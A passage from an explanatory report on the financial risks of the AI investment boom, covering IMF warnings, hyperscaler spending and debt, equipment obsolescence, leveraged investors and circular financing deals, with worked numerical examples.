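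If the seven companies made up 35 percent of the index's value and earned 35 percent of its profits, investors would be paying the same for a dollar of profit from the seven as from the rest. If investors instead paid 30 times earnings for the seven and 20 times for the rest, a 35 percent weight would correspond to about 26 percent of profits. The remaining 9 points would reflect a belief that the seven will grow faster or are safer than other companies.

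The seven companies' profits justify much of their market value. Several of them would remain very profitable even if AI disappointed. Alphabet and Meta sell advertising, Apple sells phones, and Amazon has its shops and an older cloud business. Each of these four is more diversified than a typical company in the index, so the small number of companies makes the market look slightly riskier than it is. Nvidia is the clearest exception, because its profits depend mainly on the AI boom.

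An index is just as concentrated when its largest companies earn high profits. If seven companies earn a third of the profits, the profits are concentrated too, and an event that hurts all seven would reduce both their earnings and the price investors will pay for those earnings. A saver with $35 of every $100 in these companies would lose $10.50 of it if their shares fell by 30 percent, whether or not the earlier price had been fair.

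## What could make investors lower their hopes for AI profits

According to the IMF's October 2026 report, the main thing that could lower investors' hopes is weaker or less durable investment and profits in AI. Accounts of the report add more specific triggers, such as evidence that AI needs less capital than companies are spending, economic gains that fall short of expectations, and rising bond yields. One account also lists court rulings, probably because of a translation error. AI could keep improving even if all of these happened, and cheaper AI would benefit nearly everyone except the companies that own or supply the data centres.

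### Profits that fall short or do not last

A share price already includes the profits that investors expect, so a company can grow quickly and still disappoint them. Microsoft and Alphabet both published results on 28 October 2026. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong cloud growth at both. According to 财闻's *微软Azure首秀超预期，谷歌营收利润遭双杀* (2026), however, Microsoft did better than expected, with 48 percent growth in its cloud business, Azure, while Alphabet's revenue and profit fell short of forecasts.

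One weak quarter by itself takes little off a company's value, but share prices fall a long way when investors treat it as evidence about profits over the next ten years. In her blog post *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, the IMF's managing director warns that big revenue or earnings disappointments, in particular at companies that develop AI models, could undermine expectations and hit share prices (Georgieva, 2026). These developers rent computing power from the hyperscalers, which buy chips, so a disappointment at one developer would also cast doubt on the sales of hyperscalers and chipmakers.

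The IMF's trigger also includes weaker investment, but there was little sign of that by late 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) in the third quarter, up 84 percent on a year earlier. Both that article and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) put the companies' forecasts for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. In January, their forecasts had added up to about $640 billion. IMF staff had worried in April that a long war in the Middle East could sharply slow AI investment, but the companies raised their spending plans instead.

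The IMF's annual report cites an outside estimate that worldwide AI investment could pass $2 trillion in 2026, according to 金融界's *IMF：2026年全球AI投资规模或突破2万亿美元 债务融资依赖同步扩大* (2026). That is much larger than the four companies' total, but it depends heavily on what the estimator counts as AI, so the companies' own figures are a better guide to whether spending is speeding up or slowing down.

Investors could be disappointed even if spending doesn't fall. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts left about $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, roughly what they spent in the third. If they spent $210 billion a quarter throughout 2027, the year's total would be $840 billion. That would be about 15 percent more than in 2026, a sharp slowdown from 84 percent growth the year before. Investors who had counted on years of rapid growth at the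 chipmakers would have to lower their forecasts. The companies may spend more than they have forecast, however, as they raised their plans during 2026.

Companies can lower their spending forecasts for reasons other than weaker demand. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Investors who saw only the lower number could easily have mistaken the cut for a sign of weaker demand.

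Contracts make a sudden collapse in investment less likely. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres and related costs over the coming years, according to *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an AI-generated article from the Chinese financial website 金融界. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. The totals include leases and energy, so they are not comparable with yearly capital expenditure. These commitments support suppliers' sales, but a hyperscaler whose AI revenue disappoints will still have to pay for capacity it no longer wants.

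Hyperscalers' past spending could also reduce their profits, because its cost enters their accounts over several years. If all $730 billion of the four companies' spending in 2026 went on equipment that lasts five years, it would add $146 billion a year to their costs for five years. The same spending in 2027 would add another $146 billion a year. The true figures are lower, because buildings last longer than chips, but costs would keep rising for several years after spending levelled off, and revenue would have to rise with them to keep profits steady.

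Free cash flow, the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and investments, gives an earlier warning because it counts the whole cost when the company pays it. Stan (2026) reported in The Next Web article *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that IMF staff found hyperscalers' free cash flow was falling fast. This means that the hyperscalers depend more on future revenue than their reported profits suggest. It doesn't by itself prove that the investment is a mistake, since any company that builds quickly spends cash before its new buildings earn anything.

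### What $1 trillion of equipment has to earn

AI equipment that lasts fewer years has to bring in more revenue each year to break even. As a rough example, suppose companies buy $1 trillion of equipment, and electricity, staff and other running costs take half the revenue it brings in. If the equipment lasts five years, it has to earn back $200 billion a year, which takes $400 billion of yearly revenue. If it lasts only three years, it has to earn back $333 billion a year, which takes $667 billion of yearly revenue.

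At those levels, the owners only get their money back. To earn 8 percent a year, investors would need about $500 billion of annual revenue if the equipment lasts five years, or $776 billion if it lasts three. The equipment's lifetime matters far more than the rate of return. It is also hard to predict, because a working chip may not be worth the electricity it uses once better chips are on sale.

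OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $100 billion by July 2026, according to a count in the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That is about a fifth of what $1 trillion of equipment would need to bring in if it lasted five years and earned an 8 percent return.

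The comparison leaves out some of the hyperscalers' AI revenue. They also rent computers to many other businesses, and Alphabet and Meta use AI to sell more advertising. But adding the hyperscalers' cloud revenue to the developers' revenue would count some money twice. If a customer pays a developer $100 and the developer pays $70 of it to a cloud company, the two companies report a total of $170 in revenue, although the customer paid only $100.

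The revenue the industry needs also rises as it keeps buying equipment. At their 2026 pace, the four companies that spend the most get through $1 trillion in about 16 months, though not all of it goes on AI. If the industry bought $1 trillion of equipment every year, it would eventually need about $2 trillion of revenue a year to cover the cost at the same profit margin, whether the equipment lasted three years or five. A longer life would give the industry more working equipment for the same money, but wouldn't reduce the yearly cost.

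### AI that disappoints and AI that gets too cheap

IMF staff see growing evidence that AI may succeed without investment on the hyperscalers' scale, and also think the economic gains could be smaller than expected, according to International Finance News. Hedgeweek's *IMF warns of AI correction and rising bond yields* reports both points, citing Reuters. These are nearly opposite scenarios, though news reports tend to treat them as one.

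Investors could lower their hopes if businesses try AI, find that it saves them less than they had expected, and stop buying more. AI developers' revenue would then stop growing, and data centres would be partly unused. Shares in companies outside the industry would fall too, because investors had expected AI to raise those companies' profits.

AI could also succeed and still be a bad investment for the owners of data centres. If developers learn to get the same work from a tenth of the computing power, or competition forces them to sell it for a tenth of the price, customers have to use ten times as much to keep revenue steady. If they use only five times as much, revenue halves even though AI is far more widely used. Customers such as banks, shops and hospitals would keep most of the benefit, and some of their shares might rise. Chipmakers' shares would probably fall whether AI succeeded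 in this way or disappointed, which is one reason people confuse the two cases.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost for an AI model to reach a given score on a standard test has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, which is much faster than the average.

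So far, though, cheaper AI has not reduced revenue. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that about half a year early. Customers must have used enough extra AI, or moved to expensive enough new models, to more than offset the falling price of old ones. Epoch AI's figure tracks the cost of a fixed level of ability, but many customers want the best model available, so the average price they pay falls more slowly.

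The effect of a drop in costs on an existing data centre also depends on its source. If better software lets the same chips answer twice as many questions, the owner has twice as much to sell and may gain if demand grows. If the saving comes from a new chip, the owner of old ones has to compete with rivals whose costs are lower. In the break-even example, suppose the revenue from five-year equipment fell by 30 percent each year as newer machines undercut it. To earn the same 8 percent return, the equipment would have to bring in about $860 billion in its first year, compared with $500 billion if revenue held steady. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that running costs fall along with revenue, while old chips keep using as much electricity as before.

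News that AI may become cheaper can lower the price of AI shares. In October 2026, shares in South Korean technology companies fell after a report that CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips, was making good progress with a new chip design, according to International Finance News. Cheaper memory would help almost everyone who builds or uses AI, but would lower the profits of the companies that now sell it. The report suggested stronger competition among memory makers and was not evidence that AI needs less memory.

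### Economic gains that are small or slow

Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. That would make the world economy about 5 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the gain would be about $6 trillion a year by then. After five years, it would be only about $3 trillion a year, and equipment bought in 2026 might already be worn out or obsolete.

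An industry that needed $2 trillion of revenue a year would therefore have to collect the equivalent of two-thirds of the gain after five years, or a third after ten. The gain in output isn't a strict limit on AI revenue, because companies can also pay for AI with money they used to spend on wages or other software. But even the IMF's fairly hopeful estimate seems to leave limited room for error if investment continues at this pace. IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026) similarly describes the IMF's concern as the danger that investment, borrowing and hopes for profit run ahead of actual productivity gains.

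The growth that AI has produced so far is weak evidence that profits will meet investors' hopes. IMF staff estimated in the annual report that AI-related investment added half a percentage point to American growth in 2025, but building a data centre adds to economic output even if nobody ever uses it. Georgieva similarly treats the present boom as a boost to demand and the productivity gains as a promise for the future. The annual report credits early use of AI with part of the recent improvement in American productivity, which is more encouraging, though AI's effect is hard to separate from other causes.

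If businesses were already using AI to replace a lot of labour, the effect would probably be visible in employment figures. Georgieva sees no apparent effect on the job market as a whole, although IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand for workers had dropped by about 10 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI. One would expect this early in a slow change, which could still bring large gains later, but investors who need those gains within five years have some reason to worry.

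### Court rulings and accidents

Court rulings are the most doubtful item on the list. Yicai says in one sentence that judicial decisions related to global AI development could make harm to financial markets more likely. Neither Vamvakidis and Wu nor Slashdot's summary mentions courts. The sentence probably mistranslates the English word "jurisdictions", which can mean countries or territories. The IMF would then have meant that places closely tied to the AI industry are more exposed to a fall, which would fit International Finance News's report that Asian markets could suffer most outside the United States.

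AI shares could fall if courts required developers to pay the owners of the text and pictures they use for training. A developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion and a profit of $10 billion, for example, would lose half of its profit if licences cost 10 percent of revenue. A single fine of $5 billion would do much less damage, because it would reduce profit in only one year.

Georgieva adds that cyberattacks or unsettling incidents involving the most advanced models could weaken confidence in the industry, a risk that the summaries of the report leave out. Investors might then expect stricter rules or more cautious customers, and lower their forecasts before any company's sales fell.

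### Higher bond yields

A rise in government bond yields could lower AI share prices even without any news about AI, because it raises the return investors require from shares. The share in the earlier example, whose dividends grow quickly until the tenth year, is worth about $137 at a required return of 8 percent but about $107 at 9 percent, a loss of 22 percent.

The ordinary company's share, with steady growth of 3 percent, would also fall, from $50 to about $42, or 17 percent. A jump in yields would therefore probably lower prices across the whole market, with AI shares falling somewhat more than the rest.

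The same rise in the required return has little effect on the revenue data centres need to break even. In the example with five-year equipment, going from 8 to 9 percent raises that revenue from about $501 billion a year to $514 billion, an increase of less than 3 percent. The effect is small because the equipment pays back its cost within a few years, whereas a share's dividends may stretch over decades. Hyperscalers with plenty of cash could therefore reasonably keep building while their share prices fell. Companies that have to borrow would be in a harder position, because lenders might charge them much more or refuse to lend.

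Inflation and a larger term premium have both pushed yields up, but they affect shares differently. If yields rise by one percentage point only because inflation will be one point higher, companies can probably raise their prices too, so dividends grow faster and share prices need not fall much. A larger term premium brings no faster dividend growth to offset the higher yields. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7 percent in 2026 and 4.1 percent in 2027, so some of the rise in yields probably comes from inflation and is less harmful to share prices.

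The World Socialist Web Site reports that bond yields are at their highest in more than two decades. The source is partisan, but its claim is consistent with Vamvakidis and Wu's view that yields may be returning to their levels before the 2008 crisis. A further rise would be most dangerous if AI companies reported weak results at the same time.

### Is the spending justified?

Defenders of the spending can point to demand that keeps beating forecasts. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) found both strong demand for AI and enormous spending on it in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Azure grew by 48 percent in a year when Microsoft was waiting for suppliers to deliver capacity, so the company doesn't appear to have overbuilt. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters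 and the public were furthest off, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd was already more bullish than most, but the revenue figures don't depend on his outlook.

Growth can also make the break-even figures less daunting. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled every year from $100 billion in July 2026, it would pass $500 billion in late 2028 and reach $800 billion in mid-2029. Some overbuilding may also be sensible for a hyperscaler, because it can wait for demand to catch up, whereas building too little may lose it customers to rivals for good.

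Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the hyperscalers, each of which may be right to fear falling behind, may together build more than customers will pay for. The cloud companies' fast growth is weaker evidence of final demand than it looks, because part of it comes from AI developers that may be spending investors' money. Todd's count measures revenue, not profit. To support $1 trillion of new equipment every year, the industry would need about 20 times the two developers' revenue of July 2026, and would have to earn it while the price of any given level of AI ability collapsed. Competition could then pass most of the gains to customers.

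By late 2026, the optimists have the stronger case on demand. Revenue has grown so fast that customers are unlikely to decide soon that AI is useless, and the falling cost of AI has so far brought in more business than it has destroyed. The sceptics have a stronger case on returns, because most of the equipment is too new for anyone to know how long it can earn money. The rent that customers will pay for three-year-old chips would be better evidence than another quarter of rapid cloud growth, since it reflects both how long the equipment stays useful and how quickly newer machines undercut it.

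## How borrowed money would deepen a fall in share prices

Investors' debts and companies' debts both deepen a fall in share prices, but investors' debts do so much faster. An investor who has borrowed against shares may have to sell within days, because the lender can demand money as soon as the shares lose value. A company that has issued a ten-year bond owes only the agreed interest until the bond matures, whatever happens to its share price. Its debt does harm more slowly, when new loans become expensive and it cuts investment. Hedgeweek does not distinguish between the two when it links hyperscalers' bond issues to forced selling, a risk that comes mainly from investors' debts.

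### Hyperscalers in the bond market

Investment-grade bonds are those that credit rating agencies consider fairly safe. Hyperscalers now issue about 10 percent of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 percent in 2024, as Stan reports from the October GFSR. The IMF's Background Analysis 1.1, a companion paper to the report, puts the 2024 share at about 0.5 percent, according to The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market*, an AI-assisted news article. Hyperscalers' share of all existing investment-grade bonds is smaller because other industries have borrowed this way for decades.

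American hyperscalers borrowed $115 billion directly in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in the whole of 2025, according to figures from the rating agency S&P Global reported in The DESK's article *Ratings & Analysis*. S&P expected the five largest cloud companies to spend about $750 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, or 38 percent of their revenue, and $1 trillion a year by 2029. The companies borrow because spending on this scale leaves them little free cash flow.

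IMF staff examined the finances of 73 AI-related companies in the spring. The IMF's *Online Annex 1.6 Artificial Intelligence Stack and Balance Sheet Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats capital expenditure above 35.9 percent of revenue as a sign of vulnerability. On S&P's forecast, the five cloud companies combined are now above that threshold. Staff also estimated hyperscalers' capital expenditure at about $3 trillion through 2029. If the five companies' spending rises evenly from $750 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2029, it will total $3.5 trillion over the four years.

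Forecasts of how the companies would pay have become outdated even faster. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026), the first chapter of the April GFSR, includes a July 2025 Morgan Stanley estimate of the funding for $2.9 trillion of data centres through 2028. Hyperscalers' own cash would cover $1.4 trillion, private credit $800 billion and corporate bonds only $200 billion. American hyperscalers had borrowed $185 billion by March 2026, according to S&P. Some of that money may have been spent on other things, but the companies clearly turned to the bond market sooner than Morgan Stanley had expected.

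### What strong interest coverage leaves out

Hyperscalers can easily afford their debts at present. Analysts usually judge this by interest coverage, a company's operating profit divided by the interest it owes. According to The Culled Criterion, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had interest costs of nearly $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. IMF staff still considered their coverage comfortable.

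A rough calculation supports the staff's view. Interest of $6 billion a quarter is $24 billion a year, which an operating profit of $400 billion would cover almost 17 times. If the five companies added $300 billion of debt a year for three years at 5 percent, their yearly interest would rise to $69 billion, which the same profit would cover nearly six times. If profit then fell by 25 percent, it would still cover the interest more than four times, so a hyperscaler with average finances would be far from default.

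Interest coverage doesn't count capital expenditure, which takes far more of the hyperscalers' cash than interest does. A hyperscaler in difficulty can protect its bondholders by building less, but chipmakers and construction firms then lose sales.

Investors have begun to ask hyperscalers for more interest. Since April 2026, credit spreads on hyperscalers' bonds have widened by about 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points) more than those in the wider investment-grade index. On $100 billion of new bonds, that adds $300 million a year in interest, which hyperscalers can easily pay. IMF staff reportedly see the wider spreads as evidence that investors doubt how long the profits will last.

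IESE, a Spanish business school, offers a more innocent explanation for the premium that even Alphabet and Meta pay. It attributes the premium to the volume of AI debt on sale, since sellers who bring a lot to market at once usually have to accept a lower price. Volume explains less about Oracle, which has a lower credit rating. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had risen sharply by May 2026, so lenders were already distinguishing between strong and weak borrowers.

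The official debt figures may also be too low. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, an article published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, describes "shadow borrowing", or obligations that work like debt but are largely outside a company's balance sheet. For example, a separate company might borrow $20 billion from private credit funds and insurers, build a data centre and lease it to a hyperscaler. At 6 percent, the interest would be $1.2 billion a year. The hyperscaler would cover this through its rent, but the interest would appear in the other company's accounts.

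Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings made a similar point in October, saying that the largest American hyperscalers may have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows (EconoTimes, *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't fully check the reassuring coverage figures, and a hyperscaler may find it harder to cut its costs than its bond debt alone would suggest. This doesn't show that the companies are in trouble.

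### Neoclouds have less room for error

Neoclouds are smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. Stan reports that they have more debt and lower profits than hyperscalers, and that IMF staff think they could be weak links in the industry. PIMCO, a large bond investor, places their bonds in the high-yield market, where lenders charge higher interest because default is more likely.

Suppose a neocloud has revenue of $5 billion, running costs and depreciation of $4 billion, and interest of $800 million. Its operating profit of $1 billion covers the interest 1.25 times. If rents for its chips fall by 5 percent and its costs don't change, its operating profit drops to $750 million, which no longer covers the interest. The same drop in rents would hardly affect a hyperscaler, since most of its profit comes from elsewhere.

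A neocloud can protect itself with contracts that fix the rent for several years. That works only as long as its customers can pay, and some of them are AI developers that depend on investors' money. If a neocloud defaulted, its lenders could seize the chips and rent them out cheaply to recover what they could. Rents would then fall for other neoclouds, including well-run ones, and their lenders would have reason to worry too.

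A default by a neocloud would make investors reassess every company that has borrowed to buy chips. This early signal would matter more than the losses themselves, because neoclouds are too small for their losses alone to bring down the stock market.

### When equipment goes out of date early

In Box 1.4 of the April GFSR, IMF staff examined how early obsolescence could force hyperscalers to borrow more. They used the depreciation (the yearly cost of equipment wearing out) reported by ten hyperscalers to calculate that the companies' buildings and equipment have an average useful life of about seven years. Advanced chips, which make up a large part of the cost of AI servers, could be obsolete within two.

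The seven-year average includes buildings, so it doesn't prove that hyperscalers are too optimistic about how long chips last. If a company spends $60 on chips that last five years and $40 on buildings that last 20, its yearly depreciation is $12 on the chips and $2 on the buildings. Dividing $100 by $14 gives an average life of about seven years. If the chips last only two years, yearly depreciation rises to $32 and the average life falls to about three years.

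Lower reported profits would probably hurt the share price first. The company might then need to borrow when it replaces its chips. In an illustration that is not taken from the IMF's scenarios, a hyperscaler has $100 billion of chips and takes in $60 billion a year from its operations. It spends $20 billion of that on buildings and power and pays $10 billion in dividends. If the chips last five years, replacing them takes $20 billion a year and the company has $10 billion left over. It would be $20 billion short each year if they lasted only two years, because replacements would then take $50 billion.

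The company could borrow the $20 billion each year, which would add $60 billion to its debt after three years. Halving the dividend would reduce the yearly shortfall to $15 billion. In the annex, staff estimated hyperscalers' cash balances both with dividends unchanged and with dividends halved. The company could also choose not to replace old chips, which would save cash but leave it with less computing power to sell.

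This example may overstate the harm from early obsolescence because it ignores the falling cost of computing power. If the replacements cost half as much for the same computing power, the hyperscaler needs $25 billion a year instead of $50 billion and has $5 billion to spare. It would still need to borrow if competition forced it to keep expanding, or if cheaper chips lowered the price of its services.

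IMF staff judged in April that obsolescence was essentially a business risk and not an imminent threat to financial stability, because shareholders would bear most of the loss and the companies had enough cash to absorb it. But staff added that higher debt could lead to wider economic risks. Hyperscalers have borrowed a great deal since then, so the April judgment is now less reassuring, although their interest coverage suggests that it still holds for the strongest of them.

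Lenders who take over unused chips have much less time to wait for demand than lenders did in the dot-com boom, because chips become outdated sooner. In the annex, staff note that investors in that period worried relatively little about technology going out of date. Companies had built fibre networks and undersea cables, and a lender who took over an unused cable could wait years for traffic to grow.

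### Investors who must sell

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy people and institutions, and many borrow heavily. Stan reports that their gross positions in shares, together with margin loans (brokers' loans to investors, secured on shares), have grown since 2024 to about 15 percent of advanced economies' GDP. Those economies produce a little over $70 trillion a year, so the total is more than $10 trillion.

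Much less than $10 trillion is at risk if share prices fall, because gross positions normally include bets against shares as well as bets on them. A fund that has bet $100 on one chipmaker and $100 against another has a gross position of $200, but it loses little if both shares fall by the same percentage. The $10 trillion also covers all shares, not only those of AI companies.

A fund that has borrowed as much as its lender allows has to sell shares when prices fall. For example, if the lender lets a fund hold shares worth up to three times its own capital, a fund with $100 can borrow $200 and hold $300 of shares. If the shares fall by 10 percent, they are worth $270. The fund still owes $200, so its capital falls to $70 and it can hold only $210 of shares. It must sell $60 of shares and use the money to repay part of the loan.

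The lender's demand is called a margin call. The fund could also meet it with $20 of new cash, which would raise its capital to $90, enough to support $270 of shares. But investors are often reluctant to put money into a fund that has just lost 30 percent, and some will ask for their money back.

The amount a fund has to sell rises much faster than its borrowing. The table shows funds that each start with $100 of their own money and return to their original leverage after a 10 percent fall.

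| Borrowed | Shares held at first | Own money after the fall | Shares sold | Fall that wipes out the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $90 | $0 | 100 percent |
| $100 | $200 | $80 | $20 | 50 percent |
| $200 | $300 | $70 | $60 | 33 percent |
| $300 | $400 | $60 | $120 | 25 percent |

If a fund loses all its own money, its lender bears any further loss. Yicai reports that trouble at hedge funds could spread in this way to prime brokers, the parts of large banks that lend to these funds.

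Forced sales also lower prices, which can set off more margin calls. Suppose funds with three times leverage hold a tenth of a market, and selling 1 percent of the market's shares lowers prices by 1 percent. An initial 10 percent fall then grows to a little over 12 percent before the selling stops. If buyers are scarcer, so that the same sale lowers prices by 3 percent, the total fall is about 20 percent. The size of the fall therefore depends on the supply of willing buyers as well as on how much the funds have borrowed.

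Lenders can make the selling worse by tightening their terms. If the lender in the first example becomes nervous and limits the fund's shares to twice its remaining $70 of capital, the fund can keep only $140 of its $270 of shares. It has to sell $130, more than double the original $60. This is a sensible way for the lender to protect itself, but if every lender does it on the same day, few funds can buy.

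Rising bond yields can also force funds to sell shares. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that higher yields reduce the value of bonds that borrowers have pledged as collateral. A fund that has pledged such bonds must then add collateral or repay part of its loan, and it may sell AI shares to raise the money because they are easy to sell.

Hedge funds' gross assets, including those bought with borrowed money, rose from $3.9 trillion at the start of 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026, according to Peck (2026), in *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*. The total had levelled off since late 2025. Xinhua reports that hedge funds hold only about 5 percent of the assets of nonbank financial institutions, so most of the money in the markets belongs to investors who borrow less.

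Hedge funds normally make markets steadier, because they buy what others want to sell. But because many of them own the same shares, they can also deepen a fall in prices. Nordqvist (2026), in *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds*, describes how funds facing losses or withdrawals may cut similar positions together. A fund manager who has borrowed cautiously can still lose money, because other funds' sales lower the value of the shares they both hold.

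Some funds are well below their borrowing limits. A fund that is allowed to hold shares worth three times its capital, but holds only twice its capital, can absorb a 25 percent fall without a margin call. Hedge funds' recent retreat from leveraged bond trades also caused no wider trouble, Hedgeweek reports, but the market was working normally at the time, so the retreat is weak evidence of how they would sell AI shares after a sudden shock.

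### Small investors and leveraged funds

Households can borrow from a broker to buy shares. If an investor buys $200 of shares using $100 of borrowed money, and the broker requires the investor's own stake to be at least 25 percent of the shares' value, the shares can fall by a third before the broker makes a margin call, which requires the investor to add money or sell shares. Such loans may therefore cause little selling until prices have fallen a long way, and then a great deal.

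Leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs) respond to every fall. These are funds that anyone can buy on a stock exchange, and they promise a fixed multiple, such as two or three times, of an index's or a share's return each day. To keep the promise, the fund must adjust its position before the next day. In another annex to the April report, IMF staff give the size of the adjustment as:

ΔE = L(L − 1)Ar

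L is the multiple, A is the fund's net assets at the start of the day, and r is the day's return on the underlying shares. For a fund with a multiple of three and assets of $100, a 10 percent fall gives 3 × 2 × $100 × (−0.10) = −$60, which means the fund sells $60 of shares. The hedge fund's sale is the same size because both funds are returning to three times their capital. But the hedge fund may have cash or a lender willing to wait, while the ETF has to adjust every day.

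Some ETFs bet against shares, with a multiple of, say, −1. The formula then gives −1 × −2 = 2, so these funds also add to the selling when prices fall, even though they have just made money. Both kinds of fund add to the buying when prices rise, so they may also help to inflate a boom. The funds mostly use derivatives, and the banks on the other side of those contracts trade the actual shares to protect themselves.

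It is uncertain how much trading by leveraged ETFs moves share prices. Staff studied 14 companies whose shares have leveraged ETFs tied to them, across 1,329 trading days. Over the whole period, heavier use of the funds was associated with smaller price swings within the day or had no clear link to them, depending on the measure. On the 123 days when markets were under the most downward stress, heavier use was associated with larger swings. Earlier studies also disagree. One found that the effect on prices was short-lived, partly because other traders can predict the funds' sales and prepare to buy.

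These results fit the idea that leveraged ETFs are harmless until buyers disappear, but they don't establish it. Investors may choose such funds for shares that swing more in bad markets, and with only 14 companies, a few unusual ones could strongly influence the results. In April, staff included this risk in a severe scenario in which the ETFs' selling raises volatility, sets off automatic sell orders and leads to another round of sales.

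### The IMF's proposals to limit leverage

The higher capital requirements that Vamvakidis and Wu propose would make bank loans to AI companies slightly more expensive. Suppose a bank must hold $10 of its shareholders' money against a $100 loan, and regulators raise the requirement to $15 for loans to AI companies. If shareholders want a 12 percent return and the bank can borrow at 5 percent, the extra $5 costs the bank 35 cents a year. The interest rate on the loan might rise by about a third of a percentage point. The higher rate would not stop a determined borrower, but the extra capital would let the bank absorb a larger loss.

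Their other tool, a cap on the amount of such loans, is blunter. If a bank has capital of $50 billion and may lend no more than a fifth of that to AI companies, it has to stop at $10 billion however attractive the next loan looks. Georgieva supports both tools and would also like a broader range of investors to finance AI. Losses would then be spread across more lenders, so fewer of them would be ruined.

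In its October report, the IMF calls on policymakers to curb excessive leverage among investors, including through derivatives and margin loans, according to Hedgeweek. In the April report, which has more detail on this, IMF staff want supervisors to make sure that lenders value collateral properly, limit their exposure to any one borrower and set margin requirements that don't jump during a crisis. Staff also want better data on hedge funds. Hedgeweek's *IMF calls for closer monitoring as hedge funds expand market footprint* reports the same demand from the October chapter on the industry.

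The proposed rules for banks can restrain hedge funds and many neoclouds, which borrow from banks or from private credit funds that banks lend to. They would have little effect on hyperscalers, which can sell bonds to pension funds and insurers. Stricter rules for banks could also push more AI lending towards nonbanks, where regulators know less about it.

Margin rules seem the best remedy for forced selling. If lenders never let a fund hold shares worth more than twice its capital, a fund with $100 of its own would sell at most $20 of shares after a 10 percent fall, compared with $60 under a limit of three times. Regulators would have to bring in such a limit slowly and while markets were calm, because a fund that had to go from three times its capital to twice overnight would sell $100 of shares before any price had fallen.

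## Deals in which AI companies finance their own customers

IMF staff reviewed 14 deals in which AI companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. In return, the companies promised their investors, led by hyperscalers, about $1.4 trillion in future payments for computing services or chips. Such circular financing could deepen a fall in share prices, because a supplier that has funded its customer can lose both its investment and its future sales if the customer fails.

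### How the money goes round

Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer. Lenders provide the developer with another $20 billion, secured on the chips it will buy. In return for the investment, the developer commits to buy $50 billion of the chipmaker's chips, at $10 billion a year for five years. The proportions of this hypothetical deal are close to those of the IMF's totals.

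When the companies sign the deal, the chipmaker swaps $10 billion of cash for shares of equal value, so it reports no revenue or profit, and the order doesn't count as revenue yet. But American companies disclose signed orders they haven't yet fulfilled, and analysts use these to forecast sales. Their forecasts for the chipmaker may therefore rise by $10 billion a year before it delivers any chips.

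The developer then pays $10 billion for the first year's chips. If they cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker reports revenue of $10 billion and a profit of $6 billion. The developer spreads the cost over five years, so it reports only $2 billion of expense in the first year. The chipmaker has its $10 billion back and has in effect swapped chips that cost $4 billion to make for shares priced at $10 billion. It reports the profit before anyone knows what the shares will turn out to be worth.

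Financing a customer is legal as long as the companies disclose it properly, and it differs from a fraud called round-tripping. Noahpinion, an economics blog, describes round-tripping as two companies secretly agreeing to inflate each other's revenue. If each pays the other $1 million for advertisements that neither needs, both report $1 million of sales but neither is richer. By contrast, the developer in the earlier example receives chips that it can use to earn money from its own customers.

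The German broadcaster DW reports that Microsoft and Nvidia have invested heavily in Anthropic, which agreed to buy more cloud capacity and chips from them. Under the deal, announced in November 2025, Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. The two investments could cover at most half of that spending, so Anthropic has to get the rest from its customers or other investors.

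OpenAI's deal with the chipmaker AMD gives the customer shares in the supplier. AMD announced in October 2025 that OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as it buys AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The shares work like a discount, since OpenAI can sell them to help pay for the chips. But the discount shrinks if AMD's share price falls, so OpenAI would get less help when investors were losing confidence in AI and other money was probably harder to raise.

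*Circular relationships among AI firms*, a BIS bulletin by Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), found that the supplier funded the customer in 64 percent of the circular relationships it identified. In the others, a customer had invested in its supplier or the two companies bought from each other.

### What the IMF counted

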